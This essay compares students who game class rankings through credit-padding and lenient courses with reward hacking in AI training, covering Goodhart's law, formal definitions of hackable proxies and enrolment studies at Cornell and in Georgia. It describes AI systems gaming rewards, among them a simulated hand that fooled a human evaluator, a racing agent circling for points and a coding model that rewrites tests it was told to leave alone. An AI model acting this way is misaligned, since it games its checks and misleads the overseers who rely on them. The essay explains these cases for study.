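# Credit-padding and easy courses: what students who gamed grade rankings show about reward hacking in AI training

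## Grade averages, training rewards and Goodhart's law

Class rank is a student's position among classmates by grades. Colleges use it in admissions, and some US states tie university places or scholarship money to it, so students have good reason to want a high one. They can raise their rank without learning more by credit-padding, which means adding courses mainly to improve their rank, or by choosing courses where high grades come easily.

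AI training has a similar-looking problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a system scores well but fails to do what the developers wanted the score to encourage. Grade averages and training scores are both proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what somebody wants. It is less obvious how far the resemblance goes beyond that, since a student can read the ranking rules and plan around them, while a model in training may do neither.

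### Credits, grade points and rank

A credit measures the size of a course. The US Code of Federal Regulations defines a credit hour as an amount of student work, roughly one hour of class and at least two hours of outside work a week for about fifteen weeks. Each letter grade is worth a number of grade points, commonly 4 for an A, 3 for a B and so on down to 0. A course's quality points are its grade points multiplied by its credits, and the grade point average (GPA) is total quality points divided by total credits.

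*GPA Calculation*, from the registrar of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, gives the example of a student who earns Bs in four-credit mathematics and psychology courses (12 quality points each), an A in four-credit chemistry (16) and a D in a one-credit engineering course (1). The student has 41 points over 13 credits, for an average of 3.15. If the D had been in a four-credit course, the average would have been 2.75, because each grade is weighted by the course's credits.

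Many high schools use a weighted GPA, in which courses designated as harder earn extra points, so that an A might count as 5.0. Some rankings use the sum of quality points instead of the average, which rewards different choices.

There is less agreement on what a class ranking should measure than on how to compute it. *Class Rank, GPA, and Grading*, from the US principals' association NASSP, recommends a cumulative rank that includes all courses and all students, and a system that lets students improve through persistence and hard work. This seems to treat rank as a measure of accumulated achievement. In an interview for *Stepping Out of Rank* (2017), from the educators' association ASCD, educational psychologist Thomas Guskey argues that rank exists to select talent and does little to develop it. A school that wants to select talent has to distinguish between its students, and Guskey notes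 that a hundred-thousandth of a point can decide first place.

Someone reading a transcript wants to know roughly how much a student has learned compared with classmates who had the same opportunities. Treating learning as the true goal is a slight simplification, since an admissions officer may also care about stamina, but it is close enough to work with. The comparison also assumes that classmates took comparable courses, which is less likely to hold when students choose their own.

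### How rewards train a language model

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes behaviour more likely when it scored well. A common way of applying it to a language model has four steps:

1. The model receives a task, such as a mathematics problem or a bug to fix.
2. It writes several attempts at that same task. They differ because the model picks each piece of text partly at random.
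3. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, the reward.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts like the better-scoring ones become more likely. It often does this by comparing each reward with the average for the group, and the difference is the attempt's advantage.

The cycle then repeats over many tasks. Researchers call the model a policy when they think of it as a rule for choosing actions or words. The model doesn't need to know the scoring rule or want a high score for the four steps to work. Training reinforces an attempt that happens to exploit a flaw in the scoring just as it reinforces a good attempt.

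Two of the main sources of reward in AI training are automatic checks and human preferences. Automatic checks compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on code. They are consistent and take little effort to run, but they cover only what somebody thought to check. Human preferences come from people who pick the better of two outputs. This helps because a good result is often easier to recognise than to specify in advance, as *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, points out. But people make mistakes too. The essay describes an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping to the human evaluator.

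People are also slow, so developers often use their judgements to train a reward model, which predicts what a human judge would prefer and does the scoring in their place. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) notes that a reward function may be accurate on the examples it was learned from and still steer the policy wrong, because training moves the policy towards outputs unlike those examples. The paper concludes that in practice it is often better to think of a reward function as a proxy for the objective than as the objective itself.

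### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy and predates RL on language models. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, presented "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper the next year and identifies it in a bibliography as the first reference to the law. Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

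The regularity linked the quantity of money to national income. Central banks had started setting targets for particular measures of money because those measures had tracked income well. According to a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) without naming its origin, the relationships broke down worst for the measures the banks had chosen. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge web page on the law's history, attributes the breakdown to how easily financial institutions can invent new kinds of asset. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart complains mildly of being better known for the law, a throwaway line, than for hundreds of serious articles.

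The wording of Goodhart's law that people quote most often is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's example was that the more everyone expects an upper-second degree result, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

"Ceases to be a good measure" can mean two things. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong law, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes very large values. Applied loosely to grading, this means a catalogue where every course is slightly generous is less worrying than one where a few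 courses award grades that have almost nothing to do with learning.

The slogan also covers several different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who wants some goal G, can see only a metric M, and accepts whatever has M above a cutoff. A school that gives honours to everyone with a grade average over 3.9 is in this position.

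Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the metric M equals the goal G plus random error, selecting for high M also selects for lucky errors. Suppose learning and luck both follow bell curves and contribute equally to the spread in grades. A student whose grade is two points above average is then expected to be only one point above average in learning. This happens even when nobody games the metric, and Manheim and Garrabrant say it is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

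Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high values of a measure leads to extreme cases, where the measure's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among students taking four to six courses a term, those who take more may well learn more. But a student taking eleven may not learn the most, because that load leaves too few hours for each course.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Grades correlate with learning because learning helps produce good grades, but raising grades by another route doesn't increase learning. In Manheim and Garrabrant's most direct example, a teacher changes the grades. In a subtler one, a teacher coaches students in general test-taking skills, and their scores on one test then predict their scores on another less well.

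Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. One form of it, the cobra effect, is named after a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In this form, a regulator ties an incentive to a metric, and an agent then finds another cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant. Course choice fits this pattern closely. Suppose a school introduces class rank when few students pay attention to how generously each course is marked. Leniency (a higher expected grade for the same relative performance) then adds a little noise to the ranking. Once rank is worth having, students start choosing courses for their leniency. They also keep track of their rank. An administrator in West Chester, Pennsylvania, told ASCD that students competing for the top twenty had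 worked out everyone's average within thirty seconds of getting a test back.

The online commentary *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use and that the regressional kind does not resemble what the original law was about. The second objection seems historically right, since the banks Goodhart described were reacting to a target, whereas regressional error is random. The distinction is still useful here because the two problems need different remedies. More exams will average out luck but won't stop students from seeking out lenient courses.

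The comparison with AI needs care, because a student who studies the ranking formula and enrols accordingly is a clear adversarial case, while a trained model might reach a similar result by a causal route, with no strategy involved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper treats adversarial effects as unlikely in its own experiments, because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but says later systems could well become capable of it.

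### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal definition. Write J for the reward a policy earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. For example, a student might be choosing between two schedules of four-credit courses. The numbers here are invented, and learning in each course is scored on a ten-point scale.

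| Schedule 1 | Grade | Learning | Schedule 2 | Grade | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | B | 9 | Film appreciation | A | 3 |
| Statistics | B | 8 | Introductory nutrition | A | 4 |
| History | A | 6 | History | A | 6 |
| Writing | A | 7 | Writing | A | 7 |
| **GPA / total** | **3.5** | **30** | **GPA / total** | **4.0** | **20** |

Moving from schedule 1 to schedule 2 raises the GPA by half a point and cuts learning by a third, so GPA is hackable with respect to learning. The same move would have been harmless if the two lenient courses had taught as much as chemistry and statistics, so taking an easy course is not in itself reward hacking.

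Under this definition, whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are available. Suppose the school makes chemistry and statistics compulsory and lets students choose only their other two courses. Every schedule they can still build from the courses in the table has a GPA of 3.5, so no choice can raise the GPA while lowering learning. The GPA is now unhackable, but only because it is the same for every schedule.

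Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies are rare. If policies may include any amount of randomness, a proxy is unhackable only when it or the true reward gives every policy the same score, or when both rank all policies in the same order. Two measures can agree on every fixed option and still disagree about random mixtures of them. Suppose three schedules have GPAs of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 and learning totals of 10, 28 and 30, so that both measures rank them in the same order. A lottery that gives the best schedule 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time has a higher average GPA than the middle schedule (3.6 against 3.5) but a much lower average learning total (22 against 28). The result bears more directly on language models than on students, because models pick their words by probabilities and students rarely choose courses by lottery.

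A reward is hackable if a harmful change exists, but training may never find that change. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true reward rose at first and later fell as they optimised a proxy with increasing force. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, and drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random. The pattern appeared in 19.3% of the experiments. This is not an estimate of how often language models hack their rewards, because the environments were tiny and the measure leaves out cases where the true reward falls from the beginning.

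### Permitted gaming and cheating

So far "gaming" has covered two things that schools treat very differently. Permitted gaming raises a score in ways that the rules allow but the rule-makers did not intend, while cheating breaks the rules.

Comparisons between students and AI systems often fail to separate cheating from gaming that the rules allow. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. They describe this as exploiting a loophole, but almost any school's rules would count it as cheating. Karwowski and colleagues likewise use exam cheating to explain Goodhart's law. Choosing a lenient course is different, because the school offers the course, approves the enrolment and records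 the grade. An associate superintendent of Millard Public Schools in Omaha, Nebraska, told ASCD that students gave up travel to take summer courses that added points to their GPAs, crammed in extra weighted courses during the year, and openly called it a game. Nothing in this account broke a rule, though it is one administrator's recollection and doesn't measure how common the behaviour was.

Permitted gaming, such as choosing easy courses, leaves an ordinary enrolment record, while cheating mostly stays hidden, so researchers can study permitted gaming on a scale that is hard to match for cheating. But a student who takes film appreciation for the A may be honest, unlike one who deceives a teacher by copying homework, so finding that many students choose easy courses is no evidence that they would lie. Using course choice as a model for AI deception wrongly assumes that it involves the same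 dishonesty as copying homework.

AI research distinguishes reward tampering from reward gaming, but this distinction doesn't quite match the line the school draws around cheating. Reward tampering means corrupting the process that produces the reward, for instance by altering the memory where a computer stores it. Reward gaming means getting an inappropriately high reward without such interference. Skalse and colleagues call the line between them "somewhat imprecise". Breaking into the registrar's database to change a grade would be both tampering and cheating. Copying homework is also cheating, but it would count as gaming because it leaves the grading process intact.

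Judging an AI system's behavior therefore requires knowing which rules applied besides the reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The agent had been given no rule besides the reward, and circling didn't break it, so the agent is more like the student in film appreciation than the one copying homework. A coding model that rewrites tests after being explicitly told to leave them alone is more like the student copying homework.

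## How a ranking formula decides which courses pay

The boat in that race gained by circling because the game added up its points, so every green block raised its score. Some schools rank students by their total quality points, so almost any extra course helps. Others divide that total by credits, so an extra course can lower a student's score. The aggregation rule, which turns separate grades into one score, therefore decides which courses are worth taking to improve rank.

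### Four formulas

Here c is a course's credits, g is its grade points and b is the bonus in a weighted GPA (often 1). Σ means the sum over all of a student's courses.

| Rule | Formula | An extra course helps if |
|---|---|---|
| Total of quality points | T = Σcg | its grade is above F |
| Credit-weighted average | G = Σcg / Σc | its grade is above the current G |
| Weighted GPA | W = Σc(g + b) / Σc | its grade plus bonus is above the current W |
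| GPA threshold | honours if G ≥ t | it lifts G from below t to t or higher |

The condition for the average is easy to derive. Suppose a student has C credits at an average of G, and then earns grade g in a course worth c credits. The new average is (CG + cg) / (C + c), and subtracting the old one gives

change in average = c(g − G) / (C + c).

Credits are always positive, so the average rises only if g is greater than G.

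For example, a student has 30 credits at a 3.80 average, or 114 quality points, and a rival has a 3.82 average. An A in one easy three-credit course raises the student's average to 126/33, or 3.818, which is still just below the rival's. A second A raises it to 138/36, or 3.83, which puts the student ahead. A C in one three-credit course instead would have lowered the average to 3.64, but if the ranking used total quality points, that C would have added 6 points.

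An average near the top of the scale is much easier to lower than to raise. An A is only 0.2 above this student's 3.80 average, while a C is 1.8 below it, so it would take nine three-credit A's to offset one three-credit C. The student has a strong reason to avoid any course that might go badly and a weaker reason to pile up easy ones, since getting from 3.80 to 3.90 would take another 30 credits of straight A's. If the ranking uses total grade points instead, every three-credit A adds 12 points, however many came before it.

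When all students take the same number of credits, ranking them by total quality points (grade points times credits) gives the same order as ranking them by GPA, and swapping a hard course for a lenient one helps under both rules. The rankings can differ when course loads differ. A July 2025 ranking from Peking University Law School (2025) orders students by GPA and also lists their credits. The student in first place has 123 credits and a 3.918 GPA, and one of those tied for fourteenth has 150 credits and a 3.818. If every credit carried a grade, the leader has about 482 quality points and the other student about 573. Ranking the top 23 by total points would then put the student with 150 credits first and the leader fifteenth.

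With thresholds, only students near a cutoff have anything to gain or lose. The Millard district in Nebraska, whose students called class rank a game, told ASCD it was moving to honours at 3.5, 3.75 and 4.0. If those cutoffs applied to the unweighted average above, the two easy A's would not earn the student with 3.80 a higher honour. But a B in a three-credit course would lower the average to 3.73, and the student would lose the middle honour. A student with 3.90, also over 30 credits, could get that B and keep the honour. Georgia's merit scholarship, which requires a minimum average, puts similar pressure on students close to its cutoff.

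### Padding by volume

New Albany High School in Indiana, for example, ranks students by total grade points, "not GPA", according to its *Grading, GPA and Class Rank*. An A is worth 4.0 in a regular course, 5.0 in an honours course and 6.0 in an Advanced Placement (AP) course, a college-level course that ends in a national exam. Even a D− in a regular course adds 0.7. The school limits padding by counting at most seven classes a semester. A student who has filled all seven can gain only through better grades or more heavily weighted courses, and a B− in an AP course adds 4.1 points, more than an A in a regular one.

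At Normandy High School in Parma, Ohio, extra courses led to a lawsuit. Education Week (1994) reported that the dispute apparently began when a school counsellor told a student that summer and evening courses could raise his quality-point average enough for him to pass the girl ranked first. Her family complained to the superintendent, who let her earn more quality points through independent study. Then 68 teachers signed a petition demanding an end to that arrangement. The school board decided not to name a valedictorian, or top-ranked graduate. The girl's family sued, a judge ordered the board to name one, and the board gave the title to both students. According to the girl's father, people threw eggs at the family's house and sent anonymous threats.

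Each of the two students had a claim under a different formula. Education Week's *District News Roundup* (1994) cited court documents in which the girl claimed more quality points than her rival because of the independent study, while he had a slightly higher GPA. The magazine's accounts do not make it entirely clear which figure was supposed to decide the matter, but Education Week's *Trends* (1994) explains that the school's quality-point average gave more weight to harder courses. Easy courses were therefore a poor way to climb the ranking, and both students tried to climb it by taking more courses. None of the reports names those courses, so some may still have been easy. The gaming was also permitted, since a counsellor suggested one student's plan and the superintendent approved the other's.

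A school that ranks by average can still reward students for taking more courses, because its tie-break decides the ranking when the best students all reach the maximum average. The journalist Margaret Talbot (2005) described how several seniors at Sarasota High School in Florida tied for first place in 1997. Under the school's rule, the one with the most credits would be valedictorian. One of them had found this out and quietly added courses in his final year, including an independent study in algebra that the principal thought was "probably a breeze". His rivals called it a loophole. The principal thought he had followed the school's own policy, but the school eventually persuaded everyone to accept joint valedictorians.

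Parma's two students were also reacting to each other. In *The AP Arms Race*, Klopfenstein models this kind of contest with two equally able students who can each take one more AP course. The one with the higher weighted GPA gets a guaranteed university place, and a coin toss settles a tie. If only one takes the course, that student wins. If both do, they are still tied but have less free time. Taking the course is the better choice whatever the other student does, so both take it and end up worse off than if neither had. This happens because they are competing for a place that only one of them can get, whether or not the extra course is easy.

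### Weighted grades and the cost of an art course

Schools introduced weights because the plain average could penalise students for taking harder courses. A student at an Indiana high school told Education Week (1998) that he had earned B's in honours English and calculus and ranked 28th in a class of 200, behind a few people who had taken no honours courses. He said he could easily have got an A in regular English. With a one-point bonus, a B in an honours course counts the same as an A in a regular one.

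But the bonus also raises the average that every other course has to beat. Take a student with a weighted GPA of 4.60 over 30 credits, or 138 points. An A in an unweighted three-credit art course adds 12 points, which lowers the GPA to 150/33, or 4.55. Skipping art would have been better for the student's ranking, even though an A is the highest possible grade. The same is true for anyone whose weighted GPA is above 4.0.

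Superintendents and editorial writers say that students choose courses for the grade bonus. The superintendent in Winchester, Virginia, told Education Week in 2025 that students, including his own daughter, had made "dumb decisions" to protect their GPAs. The magazine's example is a would-be engineer who takes AP Psychology without any interest in it and passes up welding, which is useful to engineers but carries no bonus. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Valedictorians* points out that the percentage of a student's courses that carry a bonus matters, not the number. It says many students avoid dance, music and Model United Nations for this reason, and that some who want French take Spanish if only Spanish has an honours class. These are opinions and anecdotes, without data on how many students do this, though the arithmetic does reward the behaviour.

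A 2003 dispute in Plano, Texas, that Talbot describes also involved unweighted A's. The top two students had averages of 4.46885 and 4.46731. The second had played basketball, which the school treated as a physical education course and graded with unweighted A's. She asked for a hearing, the school recalculated her average as 4.47647, and the board made the two students joint valedictorians.

The evidence is better on whether weights draw students into hard courses, which is their purpose. Klopfenstein and Lively (2016), in *Do Grade Weights Promote More Advanced Course-Taking?*, studied Texas high schools that changed their weights. When a school first introduced weights, the probability of taking an AP course rose by 3 to 12 percent. Raising an existing weight had only a small effect, limited to white students who did not qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Klopfenstein's earlier paper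 found that only 2.5 percent of 787 Texas schools gave AP grades no extra weight. So most schools had already made the change with the larger effect, and raising their weights further would probably do little.

One reason for the small effect may be that few students are competing. The economist David Lang told Education Week that usually only a handful of high achievers compete for first place, and that nobody ranked 312th out of 600 is fighting for 311th. Lang had earlier surveyed 232 of the 500 largest US public high school districts. *Class Rank Weighs Down True Learning* (2016) summarises his finding that many of their ranking systems gave students an incentive to take less rigorous classes or to avoid extra ones. The survey did not measure how many students acted on this incentive, which was built into the rules.

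NASSP's *Class Rank GPA Grading Policy Brief 2026* (2026) recommends that weighting not discourage students from taking unweighted courses. That is hard to reconcile with an ordinary weighted average, in which an unweighted A hurts the rank of the students who care most about it. A Virginia school system's guide, *What is GPA?*, advises students who want the best rank to get straight A's and take as many weighted classes as possible.

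### Rules that leave some courses out

A school can keep the bonus and remove the penalty by leaving some courses out of the GPA. *Taking Weight off GPAs With Electives* (Gewertz, 2007) reports that the school board in Wylie, Texas, voted in 2007 to drop electives from the GPA. Starting with that autumn's freshmen, only English, mathematics, social studies, science and foreign languages would count, so art and music could neither raise nor lower a student's GPA.

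Billings Senior High School in Montana uses a narrower rule, and only to choose its valedictorian. According to its page *Valedictorian/Class Rank*, the school counts a student's weighted grades first, then adds unweighted grades until it reaches 24 credits, leaving out any further unweighted A's. Suppose every course is worth one credit and a student has A's in 18 weighted and 6 unweighted courses, for an average of 4.75. Four more A's in unweighted art and music courses would lower an ordinary weighted GPA to 4.64, but the average under the Billings rule would stay at 4.75.

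Students still have a reason to collect weighted courses under this rule, because a nineteenth weighted A would replace one of the unweighted A's in the 24 and raise the average to 4.79. The school reports on its page that its valedictorians in 2023, 2024 and 2025 had A's in 17, 20 and 19 weighted courses, and it suggests that anyone aiming for the title consider taking two honours science courses in ninth grade. The exclusion, as worded, covers only A's, so a student who might get a B in painting can't be sure that it won't lower their average.

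Natrona County School District in Wyoming also limits what counts, but in a way that could encourage padding. Its *NCSD Class Rank* counts at most seven credits a year and 28 in all, and uses the seven that give the student the highest GPA for the year. Ignoring bonuses, a student with six A's and a B has an average of 3.86. An eighth course with an easy A would raise a plain average only to 3.88, but under the best-seven rule the A replaces the B and the average becomes 4.00. An extra course raises the GPA if its grade beats the student's lowest counted grade, even if it is below the student's average. The cap does remove the reward for volume alone, since a student who already has seven A's gains nothing from an eighth.

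### Grade averages and postgraduate places in China

Chinese universities attach a bigger reward to GPA. They can recommend students for postgraduate study without the usual entrance exam, and *PKU to remove GPA in students' evaluation reform* (Zou, 2025) reports that around 2010 they widely tied those recommendations to GPA. The article covers Peking University's decision to stop ranking new students by GPA. It quotes an education official who says students often preferred leniently graded courses because of the harm one low score could do.

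Liu's *自由选择与制度选拔* ("Free choice and institutional selection") draws on interviews and discussion groups at Peking University between 2015 and 2017. Students talked about "water courses", which have little content and are graded generously. Some said they deliberately combined three or four courses a term that they cared about with six or seven water courses to keep their average up. A science dean recalled opposing a scholarship for an applicant who had a GPA of 3.89 but had avoided nearly every difficult course.

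These students called a low grade in a high-credit course a "pit" and said that filling one could take good grades in five or even ten other courses. The university's conversion from marks to grade points made pits deeper, because grade points fell faster and faster as marks dropped below about 84 and rose more and more slowly above 85. One economics student with poor mathematics grades spent four years trying to make up for them and did not dare to attempt a second degree. A student at the university's School of Life Sciences later said that she wanted to learn mathematics and physics but took as few of those courses as possible to protect her GPA (Peking University, 2024).

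A humanities dean told Liu that the system encouraged students to take easier courses. A student who would score 70 in the hardest of three mathematics courses and 100 in the easiest gets a higher average by taking the easiest. The dean proposed multiplying grade points in difficult courses by 1.2. American schools do roughly the same with AP courses, and the change would presumably have the same side effects.

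Students took water courses to manage their workload as well as to raise their rank. Those at Peking University often took eight to ten courses a term, and some told Liu that they needed a few undemanding ones just to get through. A transcript full of easy courses could come from either motive, and interviews with a few dozen students can't show how common each was.

Li Qi, a professor of education at Beijing Normal University, argues that GPA has become a scapegoat. Interviewed by Yang (2025) for *高校取消绩点制,能让大学生不再“卷分数”吗?* ("Can abolishing GPA stop students competing over marks?"), Li blames universities and employers that rely too heavily on one criterion. Zou's history gives this some support. According to Zou, GPA worked fairly well at first after Chinese universities widely adopted it in the late 1990s, and the intense competition came after they linked it to postgraduate places. But competition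 for those places doesn't by itself explain why students avoided mathematics. If the same places had been awarded by total quality points, an extra mathematics course would have raised a student's score even with a poor grade.

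## What the records show about students choosing easier courses

Enrolment records cover far more students than interviews do, and they are most useful when something suddenly changes what students know about grades or what a grade is worth to them. This happened at Cornell University in the late 1990s, when the university put each course's median grade online, and in Georgia in 1993, when the state began paying the tuition of students who kept a GPA of 3.0.

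### Course medians at Cornell

In April 1996, Cornell's faculty senate voted to publish the median grade for each course online and print it on transcripts, so that an employer could see that a B− in a course with a C+ median may be a better result than a B+ in a course with an A median. The senate thought this might encourage students to take strictly graded courses. The university put medians online from about the end of 1997, but technical problems delayed adding them to transcripts. For years, students could look up which courses had high medians, while anyone reading a transcript saw only the student's grade.

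Bar and Zussman (2005), in *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, start from a model with two courses. Students differ in taste, meaning how much they prefer one subject to the other, and in ability. The courses differ in lenience, which the model represents by the median grade M on a scale from 0 to 1. A student's grade depends on M and on r, the student's rank in the class, which runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top:

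grade = 2(1 − M)r + 2M − 1.

Each student compares the two courses by taking the expected grade in each and subtracting a penalty, which is larger the further the course is from the student's taste.

In their numerical example, the median grade is 7/8 in the lenient course and 5/8 in the strict one. A student who would come last in either course gets 0.75 in the lenient one and 0.25 in the strict one, a difference of 0.5. The difference is 0.25 for a student in the middle of the class, and the top student gets 1 in both, so can choose by taste alone. If nobody knows the medians, half the students take each course. If everybody knows them, 65% take the lenient course, including three-quarters of the weakest students but only half of the strongest. The average grade then rises from 0.75 to 0.79, although neither teacher has changed how they grade.

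The model therefore predicts that, after Cornell published the medians, enrolment would shift towards lenient courses, the most able students would shift least, and the average grade would rise.

The registrar gave Bar and Zussman more than 800,000 records from the College of Arts and Sciences for 1990 to 2004, each covering one student in one course. To test the first prediction, they checked whether the same course drew more students after a year when its median grade was high. Before 1998, the previous median made no measurable difference to enrolment. From 1998 on, a median one full letter higher, such as an A instead of a B, was associated with 18% higher enrolment. The estimate fell to 14% after they accounted for department size and general changes over time. By the lower estimate, a course of 50 students whose median rose from B+ to A− would gain about three students.

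The registrar also counted visits to the medians website between May 2002 and December 2004. The site had about 48 visits a day outside registration periods, 85 while students could add or drop courses, and 103 while they were signing up for the next semester. This is good evidence that students looked at medians when choosing courses, though the counts can't show which courses they then chose.

The enrolment result comes from a fairly narrow set of courses. Bar and Zussman concentrated on courses above introductory level that Cornell offered once a year and that had at least ten students. This main sample has 4,318 course records, less than a third of the 14,116 in the widest one. The restrictions were sensible, because the site didn't list smaller courses, first-year students may not have known about it, and courses that ran every semester were often compulsory. But the estimate drops to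 9% when they add introductory courses, and to 3%, too small to distinguish from zero, when they include every course.

Bar and Zussman acknowledge that a high median might also come from good teaching. But good teachers ought to have attracted students before 1998 too, so good teaching doesn't easily explain why the effect appeared only then. Some other change at Cornell around the same time is harder to rule out, because every student could see the medians and there was no comparison group.

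Students may already have known which courses were easy before 1998, even though the data show no effect in those years. A course with a long-standing reputation for high grades would have had high enrolment every year, which a comparison of each course with itself can't detect. The Cornell data measure the response to new, official information, on top of whatever students already knew from each other.

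### Whether the ablest students stay away

In the model, the most able students have the least to gain from a lenient course because they expect a top grade anyway. Bar and Zussman checked this using scores on the SAT, a standardised admissions test, because grades at Cornell might already reflect course choice. For each course in the ten largest departments, they calculated the share of students who scored at least 1,450 out of 1,600. That share averaged 35%, and it was 4.5 percentage points lower when the course's previous median grade was one letter higher. They got similar results with cutoffs of 1,430, 1,440 and 1,470.

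With a cutoff of 1,490 the difference was only about one point and could easily have been due to chance. This fits poorly with the model's prediction that the very best students should be the least interested in lenient courses. Bar and Zussman suggest that there may have been too few students above that cutoff to show an effect, although such students made up about 21% of an average class.

A bigger problem is that usable SAT scores begin in autumn 1999, after the medians were already online, so there is no earlier period to compare with. Able students may have preferred strictly graded courses all along. The data are consistent with the prediction that these students are less drawn to lenient courses, but they can't show that publishing the medians contributed to this.

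The model also leaves out risk. Its top student is certain of an A in either course, but few real students can be so sure. Because one C lowers a high average so much, even a very able student might pick the lenient course to be safe.

### Grades and rankings after 1998

Average grades in the college rose from 3.10 in 1990 to about 3.30 in 2004. Course choice is only one possible reason. *What Are Grades Made Of*, an article on grading practices, points out that an instructor who grades slightly more leniently than expected pleases students and faces no penalty, and that colleagues then feel pressure to do the same.

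SAT scores at Cornell had also risen, and Bar and Zussman estimate that this explains a little under 0.03 of the nearly 0.08-point rise in the average grade between 2000 and 2004. To see what course choice might add, they simulated moving some students to a course one grade category higher, at the rate that the 18% estimate implies. In the simulation, the average grade rose from 3.25 to 3.27.

The simulated 0.02 points is about a quarter of the 0.08-point rise. This probably overstates the effect for the whole college, because the simulation covers only the kinds of course where the effect was strongest and uses the larger of the two estimates. Bar and Zussman call the calculation crude and conclude only that the effect may not be negligible.

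They also ranked each year's graduates in economics, the college's largest major, by ordinary GPA, then ranked them again after dividing every grade by the average for its course. A student who had collected A's in lenient courses would drop in the second ranking. Students who graduated from 2001 on could have used the medians throughout their degrees. The average squared difference between the two rankings was more than three times as large for them as for students who graduated between 1994 and 1997.

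Because the index squares the differences, a tripling means the typical graduate was out of place by about 1.7 times as many positions as before. The index would also rise if the department graduated more students, since a graduate could then be out of place by more positions. Bar and Zussman report similar results from several other indices, but all these results come from the economics department, where students were unusually responsive to median grades. Enrolment in economics courses rose by about 45% for each additional letter grade in the median, compared with 18% across the college.

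The journal version, *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009), tests the first two predictions as hypotheses and treats the rise in average grades as a separate exercise built on them. This separation seems fair, since the evidence for the enrolment effect comes from data, while the evidence for its contribution to grade inflation comes mostly from a simulation. *Putting grades in context* (2012), by the same three authors, uses another model to show that publishing grade distributions can make some transcripts less informative.

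The Cornell student newspaper article *Study Finds Median Grade Reports Lead to Inflation* (Cornell Daily Sun) reported that enrolment in courses with a median grade of A rose 50% between 1998 and 2004. This could have happened without any student switching courses, if enough instructors raised their medians to an A.

### Two experiments that found no change in courses

Randomised experiments have the comparison group that Cornell lacked, and the results of the two best ones suggest the opposite. *How a data-driven course planning tool affects college students’ GPA* (Chaturapruek, Dee and colleagues, 2018) tested a course-planning website at a highly selective private university in the US. The site showed each course's past grades and other information, such as weekly hours of work.

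In the first experiment, a random half of 6,516 students got an email and a link encouraging them to use the site. About 80% of this group used it, compared with 52% of the rest. The courses the two groups chose did not differ noticeably on any of eight measures, including the share of A's previously awarded and the hours the courses took. But the encouraged students got slightly lower grades, by 0.05 of a standard deviation.

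In the second experiment, 5,989 users of the site either found the panel with past grades already open on each course page or had to click to open it. Again the researchers found no clear change in course choice, and students who saw the grades by default did slightly worse.

These results don't refute Cornell's, because all students in both experiments could see grade information. More than half of the students who weren't encouraged to use the site used it anyway, and those with a closed panel often opened it. A modest shift towards lenient courses could therefore have gone unnoticed, but a strong, general one would probably have shown up.

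Students may also have taken advantage of lenience by working less in courses they expected to be easy, which could explain the lower grades. The researchers think this is possible, and they found that grades tended to be lower within the same courses. If students did work less for this reason, some cut back too much, since their GPAs went down.

### Georgia's 3.0 rule

Georgia's HOPE scholarship covers tuition, compulsory fees and a book allowance at the state's public colleges. It was worth $4,378 in 2003–04. Students who entered with at least a B average from a Georgia high school kept the scholarship if their cumulative GPA was at least 3.0 at checkpoints after 45, 90 and 135 credits. At the University of Georgia, 45 credits was a full year's load. Of the students who started in 1995, 38% lost the scholarship at the first checkpoint.

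Students could study harder to keep their funding. They could also withdraw from a course that was going badly, because withdrawn courses didn't count towards the GPA. Taking fewer credits delayed the checkpoint, and this delay guaranteed them at least one more term of funding however low their grades were. They could also look for courses with higher expected grades.

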